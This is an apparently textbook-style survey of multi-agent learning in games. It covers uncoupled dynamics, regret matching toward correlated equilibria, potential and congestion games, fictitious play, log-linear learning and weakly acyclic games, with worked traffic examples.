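Six of the nine joint actions are pure equilibria. They form a cycle from (first, first) through (first, third), (second, third), (second, second), (third, second) and (third, first) back to (first, first). At each step only one agent changes its action, and that agent is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six sides.

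If a rule drew every starting point to this loop uniformly, the loop would have to share certain features of its shape with the space of all mixed strategies. But the loop has a hole and that space does not, so some starting points must stay away from the loop permanently. The proof makes this precise with the Conley index, a tool from topology that assigns algebraic data to the regions where a moving system can end up.

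The result depends heavily on what "uniform" means. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent points to be exactly the equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if a system that starts there can return with occasional nudges, however small the nudges must be. Consider a rule that picks one equilibrium z on the loop and moves every joint strategy straight towards it, slowing to a stop wherever there is an equilibrium on the way. The agents reach an equilibrium from every starting point. But nudges could carry them from z along the loop, where the rule doesn't move them, to its far side, and after another nudge the rule could take them straight across to z again. The points they cross are chain recurrent without being equilibria, so the rule fails the strict definition.

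*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) ranks the possible definitions of reaching equilibrium by strength. The weakest requires only that play converge to some equilibrium from every starting point. A stronger one adds a Lyapunov function, a measure of progress that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium. The strongest also requires every equilibrium to be a resting point and the function to have the same value at all connected equilibria, such as those on the loop. The impossibility theorem applies only to the strongest definition. The rule that moves play straight toward a chosen equilibrium satisfies the others in every game.

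Milionis and colleagues had already noted that this rule meets even their own definition in games without numerical coincidences, which have finitely many isolated equilibria. Slightly perturbing the payoffs in the table produces such a game. But they also proved that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and for tolerances up to about 0.09, there are games in which no rule has exactly the approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent points. A game drawn at random has a positive chance of being one of these.

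A rule that heads straight for an equilibrium is hardly learning, because computing the direction requires having already found the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues therefore consider how hard a rule is to compute. They call a rule locally tractable if a computer can work out its next step in time polynomial in the size of the game. They conjecture that no locally tractable rule converges to equilibrium in every game, unless finding equilibria is itself easy, which most complexity theorists doubt. The conjecture is hard to prove because a locally tractable rule could still take exponentially many steps. So far, they have proved a version for rules whose Lyapunov function is also easy to compute.

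Neither this conjecture nor the theorem of Milionis and colleagues covers rules that use randomness or the history of play, so Hart and Mas-Colell's random search is consistent with both.

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, November 2026) extends the study of uncoupled learning to agents whose strategies are quantum states. Each agent receives a physical copy of the other's state and can change its own only by operations that quantum mechanics permits. In the paper's games, one agent has a dominant strategy and the other's best reply is a mirror image of it, which no physical device can produce from an unknown state. Without memory, the second agent cannot reach equilibrium in every game of a family of four. Two classical bits of memory are enough for those four games, but no finite memory is enough for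 all games of this type.

### The equilibria that uncoupled rules do reach

These results do not apply to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying, whatever it is told. For example, a traffic light could send one driver north and the other south, choosing at random each day which driver goes north. Both would obey, and each would average 12.5 minutes.

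The mismatching game has correlated equilibria that are better than its Nash equilibrium. In one, the mediator chooses with equal probability among the six joint actions in which the three agents do not all play the same action. An agent told to play A knows that the next agent plays B with probability 2/3, so it obeys and gets 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 at the Nash equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, showed that agents can reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. In their form of regret matching, an agent that last played action j calculates its regret for every other action k, which is how much more it would have received, on average over all stages so far, if it had played k each time it played j. It switches to each k that has positive regret with a probability equal to that regret divided by a fixed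 constant, and repeats j with the remaining probability. The constant is large enough that this probability is always positive.

Suppose the two drivers both start on the north road and use a constant of 20 minutes. Each has a regret of 5 minutes for not going south, so each switches with probability 5/20, or 1/4. If only driver 1 switches, neither has positive regret the next day. Driver 2, for example, would have gained 5 minutes by going south on the first day but lost 15 on the second. They have reached a pure equilibrium and stay there.

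Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in every finite game, if all agents follow this procedure, the long-run frequencies of joint actions converge almost surely to the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies approach that set if and only if every agent's regrets fall to zero. The rule is uncoupled because each agent computes its regrets from its own payoff function and the actions it has seen. But the frequencies need not converge to a single distribution. They either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or keep leaving the set of correlated equilibria by ever smaller amounts.

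The contrast with Nash equilibrium is partly due to geometry. The correlated equilibria of a game satisfy linear inequalities, one for each agent and pair of actions, so they form a convex set with flat faces. Nash equilibria are fixed points and can form a much more complicated set, like the loop above. The other reason is that a Nash equilibrium requires agents to randomise independently, but agents who react to the same history become correlated through it. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly proposed a conservation law, under which coordination must enter either through the equilibrium concept or through the rule that leads to it.

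### Families of games that carry information

The remaining premise of the 2003 theorem is that the rule must work in a whole neighbourhood of games. The proof uses this premise when it varies agent 3's payoffs while keeping agent 1's fixed. This is impossible in a two-agent zero-sum game, where each agent's payoffs are the negative of the other's. An agent that knows the game is zero-sum can therefore work out the other's payoffs from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that a special family of games can in this way give an agent information about the others' payoff functions. An uncoupled rule for such a family still meets the definition, but its agents know more about each other's payoffs than the definition suggests.

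They extend the remark to two-agent potential games. It holds fully when both agents receive the same payoff, as when two delivery vans are both charged for their combined travel time. In other potential games, an agent can infer from its own payoffs how its choices affect the other's incentives, but not all of the other's preferences. In the mismatching game, agent 3's payoff depends on what agent 1 does, but nothing in agent 1's payoffs reflects this. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-agent zero-sum games, two-agent potential games and games solvable by repeatedly removing dominated actions as families in which uncoupled rules are guaranteed to converge to the set of Nash equilibria.

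## Potential games and improvement by single agents

In a potential game, agents can reach an equilibrium simply by taking turns to switch to something better for themselves. In an exact potential game, there is a function φ over joint actions that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action:

U_i(a′_i, a_−i) − U_i(a″_i, a_−i) = φ(a′_i, a_−i) − φ(a″_i, a_−i)

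This must hold for every agent, every pair of its actions and every combination of the others' actions. Marden and colleagues give a small example:

| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: U** | 0, 0 (φ = 0) | −1, 1 (φ = 1) |
| **Agent 1: D** | 1, −1 (φ = 1) | 0, 0 (φ = 2) |

There are four switches to check. If agent 2 plays L, agent 1 gains 1 by moving from U to D, and φ rises from 0 to 1. If agent 2 plays R, the same move raises agent 1's payoff from −1 to 0 and φ from 1 to 2. Agent 2 gains 1 by moving from L to R whether agent 1 plays U or D, and φ rises by 1 in both cases.

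In an identical-interest game, all agents receive the same payoff, and that payoff serves as the potential. In the example, by contrast, the payoffs in every cell sum to zero, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. If both agents improve in turn, they move from (U, L) to (D, R) and φ rises from 0 to 2, but each ends up with the payoff it started with, so a higher potential does not necessarily mean higher welfare.

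Two weaker conditions are also common. In a weighted potential game, each agent's gain equals the change in φ multiplied by a positive constant of its own, as when one driver measures travel time in minutes and the other in seconds. In an ordinal potential game, the gain and the change in φ need only have the same sign. For example, if drivers mind each extra minute more than the last, an exact potential for their travel times is still an ordinal potential for their payoffs. In a generalised ordinal potential game, φ need only rise whenever the agent's payoff does.

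### Congestion games

Road traffic gives potential games because of a result that the economist Robert Rosenthal published in 1973. In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the stretches of road that make up a route. Resource r costs each of its users c_r(k) when k agents use it, and an agent's payoff is minus the sum of its costs. If σ_r(a) is the number of agents using r, the potential is

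φ(a) = −Σ_r [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(σ_r(a))]

Suppose five drivers share the two roads of the earlier example, with the north road taking 10k minutes for k cars and the south road 10k + 5. With four cars on the north road and one on the south, the trips take 40 and 15 minutes, and φ = −(10 + 20 + 30 + 40) − 15 = −115. If one driver moves from north to south, that driver's trip falls from 40 minutes to 25. The potential becomes −(10 + 20 + 30) − (15 + 25) = −100, so it rises by 15, the number of minutes the driver saves. The switch removes the last term from the north road's sum and adds one to the south road's, and these two terms are the driver's old and new travel times. The same holds for any cost functions and for routes made of many stretches.

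Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who introduced potential games in 1996, proved the converse. Every finite potential game is equivalent to some congestion game.

### Why single moves must stop

If agents make better replies one at a time, in any order and from any starting joint action, each move raises φ, so play never returns to an earlier joint action. There are finitely many joint actions, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only where no agent has a better reply, which is a pure equilibrium. The five drivers stop after the one switch above, because a driver on the north road now takes 30 minutes and would take 35 on the south, while a driver on the south road takes 25 and would take 40 on the north.

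The proof bounds the number of moves only by the number of joint actions, which is 10^100 for 100 vehicles on ten roads. The payoffs sometimes give a tighter bound. For the five drivers, φ always lies between −175 and −100, and each better reply raises it by at least 5, so they can make at most 15 moves.

The proof also does not show that the equilibrium is a good one. Suppose two drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 20 minutes and a narrow one that takes 10 minutes for one car and 19 for two. If there is one driver on each road, the driver on the wide road can save a minute by switching, which raises φ from −30 to −29. But the other driver's trip then takes nine minutes longer, and the total travel time rises from 30 minutes to 38. The game's only equilibrium is for both drivers to take the narrow road. A designer can add tolls that turn φ into minus the total travel time.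 In games with several equilibria, a designer can also add noise that favours the one with the highest φ.

### When agents move at the same time

The proof also requires agents to move one at a time, which they may not do without a shared schedule. For the first section's two drivers, who kept switching roads together, φ is −30 when both are on the north road. Either driver could raise it to −25 by moving alone, but it falls to −40 when both move.

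Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that cycles like this are typical of random potential games with two agents and many actions. Play soon alternates between two joint actions. From either one, a switch by a single agent leads to one of the same two equilibria, depending on which agent switches, just as one driver switching from "both north" or "both south" splits the drivers. In their simulations with three or more agents, simultaneous best replies usually reached an equilibrium quickly, even without inertia.

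Inertia guarantees convergence because it lets one agent move alone. If each of n agents switches with probability α when it has a better reply, a given one of them moves alone with probability at least α(1 − α)^(n−1). From any joint action, there is therefore at least some fixed positive chance that a series of single moves raises φ all the way to an equilibrium. Such a series eventually occurs, and play then stays at the equilibrium because no agent has a better reply. In *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024), an agent that is not playing a best reply picks at random from its better replies and its current action, so it needs no separate inertia setting.

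The argument is a poor guide to how large groups behave in practice. If 100 drivers all want to move and each independently does so with probability one-half, the chance that exactly one moves is about 8 in 10^29. Marden describes inertia as a proof device that gives one of many paths to equilibrium, and reports that simulations converge much faster than the proof suggests.

### Fictitious play

Agents that reply only to the last joint action ignore earlier play. In fictitious play, agents use the whole history by replying to the frequencies of one another's past actions. Each agent treats the others as if they drew their actions independently with those frequencies. Monderer and Shapley proved that in potential games the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria.

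As with Hart and Mas-Colell's cycling rule, the two drivers' frequencies can match the mixed equilibrium even though they are on the same road every day. If both start on the north road, and each stays on the previous day's road when indifferent, both take the south road on days 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the north road on all other days.

This outcome depends on the drivers' identical histories. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) shows that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges to a pure equilibrium in almost every potential game and from almost every starting point. In that version, if one driver starts with a slightly higher frequency of going north, that frequency passes the equilibrium value of 3/4 first. From then on, the other driver goes only south.

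Each agent also still has to track every other agent. With 100 drivers and ten roads, a driver who computes a best reply directly has to average over 10^99 combinations of the others' choices.

### Treating the other agents as one

Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, studied a variant in which each agent replies to the frequencies of the others' joint actions. This looks even harder, since there are 10^99 joint actions to count. But the expected payoff from an action b is then simply the average of what b would have paid at each past stage, and an agent can update that average without any tallies:

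V_i^b(t+1) = [t/(t+1)] V_i^b(t) + [1/(t+1)] U_i(b, a_−i(t))

Each driver therefore stores ten numbers, one for each road. As in regret matching, updating them requires only oracle information, not a record of who else was on each road.

Counting joint actions can also give better predictions. Marden gives a game in which three agents always receive the same payoff and each chooses a or b. They start at (a, a, a), where each would gain by switching alone, so all three switch and reach (b, b, b), a strict equilibrium with payoff 1. Under fictitious play, agent 1 then gives equal weight to all four combinations of the others' actions. These include agent 2 playing a while agent 3 plays b, which has never occurred but would give agent 1 a payoff of −100 for playing b. Agent 1 therefore switches to a, and play leaves the equilibrium. Under the joint-strategy rule, agent 1 considers only the two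 combinations that have occurred. Against these, b would have given it 1 both times, while a would have given 0 and then −1, so it stays with b.

With two agents, the joint-strategy rule is the same as fictitious play, so without inertia the two drivers would still travel together. With inertia, an agent repeats its action if that action has the highest average. Otherwise, it either switches to an action with the highest average or repeats its old one, each with positive probability. If both drivers start on the north road and only driver 1 moves, driver 2's averages after two days are −15 for north and −20 for south, so driver 2 stays on the north road. Driver 1's averages are −20 for north and −15 for south, so driver 1 stays on the south road.

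Marden, Arslan and Shamma proved that play under this rule converges almost surely to a pure equilibrium in every finite generalised ordinal potential game in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. The proof is simplest when the agents give more weight to recent stages. Inertia can then make them repeat a joint action until it dominates their averages. At that point there is a chance that a single agent moves to a best reply, which raises φ. If the agents weight all stages equally, the number of repetitions needed to dominate the whole history keeps growing. For this case they show that a moving agent's recent experience needs to outweigh only the period in which its action was no longer the best one.

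Marden simulated the recency-weighted version with 100 drivers on ten parallel roads whose delays grew quadratically. Drivers who wanted to switch roads did so with probability one-half, and each new day counted for 3 per cent of the average. Within the 200 simulated days, the number of cars on each road stopped fluctuating and the delays on all the roads became nearly equal. Nearly equal delays are expected at an equilibrium with many drivers, since one car barely changes any road's delay.

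### From known payoffs to received payoffs

Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, found that fictitious play tolerates enough error to work without oracle information. They considered processes in which the agents' joint strategy σ moves according to

σ(n+1) = (1 − α(n+1)) σ(n) + α(n+1) [b(n) + M(n+1)]

Here b(n) is a joint strategy that gives each agent within ε(n) of its best possible payoff against σ(n), and M(n+1) is a disturbance. The errors ε(n) and step sizes α(n) must shrink to zero, the disturbances must average out, and the step sizes must sum to infinity so that the process does not stall. Ordinary fictitious play has no errors or disturbances and uses steps of 1/n. All such processes converge to the set of Nash equilibria in potential games, in two-agent zero-sum games and in almost all two-agent games where one agent has only two actions.

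Leslie and Collins then built a payoff-based rule that fits this form. Each agent keeps a mixed strategy and an estimate of each action's payoff. After every stage, it moves the estimate for the action it played towards the payoff it received, and shifts its strategy slightly towards the actions with the highest estimates. The estimates change faster than the strategies, so the other agents' strategies are nearly stationary while an agent estimates its payoffs. No action's probability falls so fast that the agent stops trying it. The errors in the estimates therefore vanish, and with probability 1 the agents' actual strategies converge in the same classes of games as fictitious play.

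This doesn't contradict Babichenko's theorem, because the guarantee covers only some classes of games and allows the limit to be a mixed equilibrium. It also doesn't bound how fast the strategies converge. In the paper's simulation of a game with two agents and two actions each, the strategies were still spiralling towards the equilibrium after ten million stages.

### Games that almost have a potential

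Monderer and Shapley showed that a game has an exact potential if and only if the moving agents' gains sum to zero around every closed loop of single-agent switches. In the two drivers' game, the gains around the loop from "both north" through "both south" and back sum to 5 − 15 + 15 − 5 = 0. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, every step in one direction around the loop gains the moving agent 2, for a total of 8, so the game has no exact potential. Real payoffs seldom satisfy this condition exactly.

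Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, measure how far a game is from a potential game by comparing what an agent gains from the same switch in the two games. The largest difference over all switches is δ. They prove that if agents chosen at random make better replies one at a time, play eventually stays among joint actions from which no agent could gain more than δh by switching, where h is the number of joint actions. If play never stops, it must keep going round loops of at most h better replies. The gains round a loop sum to zero in the potential game, so they sum to at most δh in the actual game. Since every gain in the loop is positive, none can exceed that total.

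In the paper's example, two colleagues each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. If both work, each gets 90. If both shirk in the same place, one gets 1 and the other −1. Replacing those two payoffs with 0 gives an identical-interest game, so δ = 1. There are nine joint actions, so δh = 9. Unless both are working, at least one of them could gain more than 9 by switching actions, so better replies always lead both to work. The bounds for fictitious play are looser, but each colleague still works at least 88 per cent of the time in the long run.

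Similarity to a game that is not a potential game gives no such protection. Candogan and colleagues describe two games that differ only in whether one payoff is slightly above or below zero. Better replies reach an equilibrium in one game and cycle forever in the other, where one agent gains 2 on every round.

The bound δh also weakens quickly as games grow. For 100 drivers on ten roads, h is 10^100, so even a discrepancy of a microsecond makes the bound meaningless. But the proof uses h only to limit the length of a loop, so the guarantee is much stronger in a large game whose better replies can form only short loops.

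## Log-linear learning

Agents that only switch to better replies stop at the first equilibrium they reach, even when another has a higher potential. In log-linear learning, an agent sometimes picks a worse action, but does so less often the more that action would lower its payoff. These mistakes let the agents leave a poor equilibrium. In an exact potential game with low noise, they spend most of their time at the joint action with the highest potential.

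At each stage, chance picks one agent, which may revise its action while all the others repeat theirs. The revising agent i works out what each of its actions would pay against the others' last actions, and picks action b with probability

exp(U_i(b, a_−i)/τ) / Σ_c exp(U_i(c, a_−i)/τ)

where the sum runs over all of agent i's actions c. The positive number τ is the noise level. If τ is very large, the agent picks almost uniformly at random. If τ is close to zero, it almost always picks a best reply. The logarithm of each probability is a linear function of the payoff, which gives the rule its name. Economists also call it logit learning.

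The economist Lawrence Blume brought the rule into game theory in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), which studies agents on a lattice who play only with their neighbours. The title refers to physics, where a similar formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a given state.

### The long-run distribution

In an exact potential game, the long-run probability of joint action a is

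μ(a) = exp(φ(a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(φ(a′)/τ)

The proof uses detailed balance, the condition that the chain moves from a to a′ as often as it moves back. If this holds for every pair of joint actions, no joint action gains or loses probability, so μ is stationary. Only pairs that differ in one agent's action need checking, since only one agent moves at a time. Let that agent be i, let q be the chance that it gets to revise, and let Z be the sum in the rule's denominator. The two flows are

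from a to a′: μ(a) · q · exp(U_i(a′)/τ) / Z

from a′ to a: μ(a′) · q · exp(U_i(a)/τ) / Z

Z is the same in both flows because it depends only on the other agents' actions. The flows are therefore equal if φ(a) + U_i(a′) = φ(a′) + U_i(a), which is the definition of an exact potential with the terms rearranged. The chain is irreducible because the agents can get from any joint action to any other, and aperiodic because a revising agent may repeat its old action. Its distribution therefore converges to μ from any starting point.

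Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Both receive 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ. This common payoff is the potential. At τ = 0.5, the weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for (A, A), e² ≈ 7.4 for (B, B), and 1 for each of the other two joint actions. The weights sum to 64, so the agents are at (A, A) 85 per cent of the time.

The joint action with the highest potential may not have the highest welfare. In the previous section's example of the wide and narrow roads, the rule at low noise favours the outcome with the longer total travel time. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, describe this as a well-known problem in congestion games. A later section covers their variant of the rule, which selects efficient equilibria.

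### The price of low noise

Lower noise concentrates play on the best joint action, but it also makes the agents slower to leave a poor one. For the game above, the long-run shares and the average wait are:

| Noise level τ | Both choose A | Both choose B | Agents differ | Average wait from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 9 stages |
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 3% | 18 stages |
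| 0.25 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.07% | 112 stages |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | 44,000 stages |

At (B, B), a revising agent would lose 1 by switching to A, so it switches with a probability of only 12 per cent at τ = 0.5 and 1.8 per cent at τ = 0.25. If it does switch, there is an even chance that the same agent revises next, and it will probably go back to B. The wait to leave this poor equilibrium is therefore about 2e^(1/τ) stages. If switching lost the agent 2 instead of 1, the exponent would double.

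A designer who anneals the noise faces the same trade-off at every step.

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, gave the first bound on the waiting time that holds for all potential games. If the potential lies between 0 and 1 and each of n agents has A ≥ 4 actions, the expected potential comes within a chosen margin of its maximum after a number of stages that grows as n²A⁵e^(4/τ). The noise level τ must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. With 100 drivers on ten roads, for example, each poor joint action may be very unlikely, but there are so many that together they can have most of the probability unless τ is small. Because τ shrinks with n, the bound is exponential in n. Maddux and colleagues consider this unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding the joint action with the highest potential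 is NP-complete.

### When several agents revise at once

In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) asked which of the rule's assumptions an engineer can drop. They gave up the explicit formula for the long-run distribution but kept the weaker property that only the joint actions with the highest potential are stochastically stable.

Log-linear learning assumes that only one agent revises at each stage. With the two drivers choosing between the north and south roads, if one driver revises each day and τ is 1 minute, they are on different roads 99.7 per cent of the time. If both revise every day, driver 1's road today depends only on driver 2's road yesterday, and vice versa. In the long run, their choices on any given day are independent, and each driver goes north with the same probability q. They are therefore on different roads on a fraction 2q(1 − q) of days, which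 is at most one-half, however low the noise.

Marden and Shamma proved that groups of agents can revise together under certain conditions. If each agent independently decides to revise with a small probability w, a given pair revises together with probability w². These joint revisions do no harm if they are rare compared with the mistakes the rule relies on, so w has to fall as the noise falls. Each agent then goes through most stages without revising.

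Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu (2022) avoid this slowdown by letting agents revise together only if none of them affects another's payoff or available actions. Agents draw random priorities to decide who may revise. The result is therefore the same as if the agents had revised one after another.

### When agents cannot reach every action

A robot can usually move only to nearby positions. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, gives a game in which this changes the outcome. Both agents receive the payoff shown:

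| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: M | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Agent 1: D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

Agent 2 cannot move directly between L and R. Suppose a revising agent applies the usual formula to the actions it can reach. To get from (U, R) to (D, L), agent 2 must first move to M, which lowers its payoff by 9. From M it could return to R and receive 9, so choosing L, which gives 0, is a second mistake of the same size. The probability of both mistakes is of the order of e^(−18/τ). To get from (D, L) to (U, R), agent 1 makes one mistake by moving from D to U, which lowers its payoff by 10. Agent 2 then loses nothing by moving from L to M, and gains by moving on to R. The probability of this path is of the order of e^(−10/τ), so as the noise falls the agents spend nearly all their time at (U, R), although (D, L) gives a higher payoff.

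Binary log-linear learning fixes this problem. The revising agent draws one reachable alternative at random and applies the formula only to that action and its current one. When agent 2 draws L at (U, M), it switches with probability one-half, because both actions give it a payoff of 0. Getting from (U, R) to (D, L) now takes a single mistake with a payoff loss of 9, compared with a loss of 10 for the return, so play again favours (D, L).

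Shamma (2009) reports in *Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems* that the binary rule has the same long-run distribution as the original if every action is always available. The chance of drawing a′ at a then equals the chance of drawing a at a′, so the flows still balance. When the available actions are restricted, these chances can differ. Agent 2 has two actions to draw from at L but three at M, which skews the distribution by a constant factor that matters less as τ falls. The joint actions with the highest potential remain the only stochastically stable ones if each agent can get from any of its actions to any other in some number of steps and can reverse every step.

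Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018) combined the two relaxations in *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning*, so that a group of agents revise their actions at the same time and each compares its current action with one reachable alternative.

### When agents do not know what other actions would pay

The original rule needs oracle information, while the binary rule needs only two payoffs per revision. Maddux and colleagues' bound for the binary rule is only eight times as large as the bound for the original rule.

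In Marden and Shamma's payoff-based version, each agent has a baseline action and a baseline payoff. It plays the baseline action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. If it receives payoff u and its baseline payoff is u_b, it makes the action it has just played, together with u, its new baseline with probability

exp(u/τ) / [exp(u/τ) + exp(u_b/τ)]

and otherwise keeps the old one.

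Suppose both agents in the coordination game have baseline action B and baseline payoff 1, and τ is 0.5. Agent 1 tries A, receives 0, and makes A its baseline action with probability 12 per cent. If it does, and agent 2 later tries A while agent 1 is playing it, agent 2 receives 2 and adopts A with a probability of at least 88 per cent. Under simple experimentation, agents never adopt an action that lowers their payoff, so they would leave (B, B) only if both tried A at the same stage.

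When two agents experiment at once, each attributes the combined effect to its own change. The experiment rate ε must therefore be small compared with the probability of mistakes, and it must fall as τ falls. Marden and Shamma use the resistance-tree method, explained in the section on small experiments, to prove that only the joint actions with the highest potential are then stochastically stable. A small ε adds a second source of delay, because agents rarely experiment.

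Maddux and colleagues show that the original rule tolerates errors of up to τ/2 in the measured payoffs. However, the guaranteed potential falls in proportion to the errors, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in large systems the guarantee is useful only when the errors are very small. In *Distributed Learning in Noisy-Potential Games for Resource Allocation in D2D Networks*, Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux (2019) designed a binary rule for wireless devices that can only estimate their data rates, and proved that it converges to an optimal allocation.

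An agent may also misperceive what the others are doing. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents who each choose 0 or 1, gain by matching their neighbours, and learn their neighbours' actions over links that flip each message with probability p. If a revising agent averages over many messages, every payoff difference it perceives is multiplied by 1 − 2p. The long-run distribution is then the same as with error-free links and a noise level of τ/(1 − 2p) instead of τ. If the links flip a tenth of the messages, agents with τ = 0.4 behave as if τ were 0.5, and a designer who knows p can compensate by lowering τ. If an agent acts on a single message from each neighbour, detailed balance generally fails and there is no such formula. The two versions agree approximately when τ is large.

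### Without an exact potential

The proof of detailed balance requires every agent's gain to equal the change in φ. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, found that the rule still leads to equilibria in a wider class of potential games, but that outside exact potential games it can fail to select the equilibrium with the highest potential.

A change of units is enough to cause this failure. Suppose two agents have a common payoff that measures time saved in minutes:

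| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 2 | −2 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 1 |

At τ = 0.5 the agents are at (A, A) 87 per cent of the time. If a programmer enters agent 2's payoffs in seconds, which multiplies them by 60, the better replies and equilibria stay the same and the game still has a weighted potential. But the agents are then at (A, A) only 12 per cent of the time and at (B, B) 88 per cent.

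Agent 2 now almost never makes a mistake, so only agent 1's mistakes can move play from one equilibrium to the other. Agent 1 loses 2 by leaving (A, A) and 3 by leaving (B, B), so it leaves (A, A) more often. Multiplying agent 2's noise level by 60 as well would restore the original distribution. A designer who uses log-linear learning therefore has to make sure all agents measure payoffs on the same scale, which better replies do not require.

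Other games lack even a weighted potential of this kind. In *Priority Coordination Games*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles at a crossing without signals, where each vehicle announces a priority level and wants to go early. In an example with two vehicles, each can announce level 0 or 1, and vehicle 1 goes first if they tie. If both announce 0, vehicle 2 gains one place by raising its level to 1. Vehicle 1 then gains one place by doing the same. Vehicle 2 and then vehicle 1 can return to 0 without either gaining or losing a place. The gains around this loop sum to 2, so the game has no exact potential.

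Lin and colleagues split the vehicles' incentives into a part that a potential can represent and a remainder that circulates around such loops. For eight vehicles at a two-lane crossing, the remainder accounts for one-fifth of the sum of the squared gains. When noise is high and every vehicle is equally likely to revise, the long-run distribution is still close to the one given by the best-fitting potential. But detailed balance fails, and play goes round the loops more often in one direction than in the other. Better replies still end at an equilibrium despite the remainder. If a fixed order of the vehicles settles ties, all pure equilibria send the vehicles through in the same order.

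## Weakly acyclic games

Better replies can lead to equilibrium even in games with no potential of any kind. It is enough for the game to be weakly acyclic, meaning that from every joint action, some sequence of better replies by one agent at a time leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle.

The property is easiest to see in a graph where each point is a joint action and an arrow runs from one point to another whenever a single agent can raise its payoff by making that change. A pure equilibrium has no arrows leaving it. The arrows never form a loop in a generalised ordinal potential game, but they may in a weakly acyclic game. A game can have an equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game whose only equilibrium is (γ, γ), no arrow leads into that point, so better replies never reach it.

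### A loop with one way out

Marden and colleagues give an example with two agents and three actions each:

| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: C | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: U** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1: M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (U, R). Suppose play starts at (M, L). Agent 1 cannot do better there, but agent 2 can go from 0 to 1 by moving to C. At (M, C) agent 1 gets 0, and its best reply is D, which gives 1. At (D, C) agent 2's best reply is L. At (D, L) agent 1's best reply is M, which takes play back to (M, L). In each of these four cells only one agent can gain by switching, and it has only one best reply. Agents that make best replies therefore cycle through the four cells forever, and inertia only slows the cycle.

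Play can leave the loop at (M, C), where agent 1 can raise its payoff to 1 by moving to D or to 0.1 by moving to U. If it moves to U, agent 2 can then raise its own payoff from 0 to 1 by moving to R, which brings play to the equilibrium. From each of the other cells outside the loop, a single better reply reaches the equilibrium. If the 0.1 were 0, the equilibrium would be the same but the game would no longer be weakly acyclic.

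So the game is weakly acyclic under better replies but not under best replies. The second property is stricter, because every improving best reply is also a better reply. Both properties are called "weakly acyclic" in the literature. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, use the term for the version with better replies, while *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* uses it for the version with best replies. A designer who chooses a best-reply rule because a game is "weakly acyclic" needs to check which version the author meant.

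The third and oldest version is Young's definition from 1993. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, points out that it also counts moves between equally good best replies. Under this definition, a path has to end at a strict equilibrium, which rules out the unstable equilibrium (b, b) in Nash's example.

### Why better replies with inertia converge

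Consider any rule under which an agent repeats its action if that action is a best reply, and otherwise has probability at least α > 0 of repeating it and probability at least α of switching to each of its better replies.

Every joint action in a weakly acyclic game has a path of better replies to a pure equilibrium. Let L be the greatest length, over all joint actions, of the shortest such path. At each step of a path, the chance that the right agent makes the right switch and the others stay put is at least α^n, where n is the number of agents. The chance of reaching an equilibrium within L stages is therefore at least ρ = α^(nL), wherever play starts. No agent moves once play reaches an equilibrium, so the chance of still being away from equilibrium after mL stages is at most (1 − ρ)^m. This bound tends to zero as m grows, so play settles at a pure equilibrium with probability 1.

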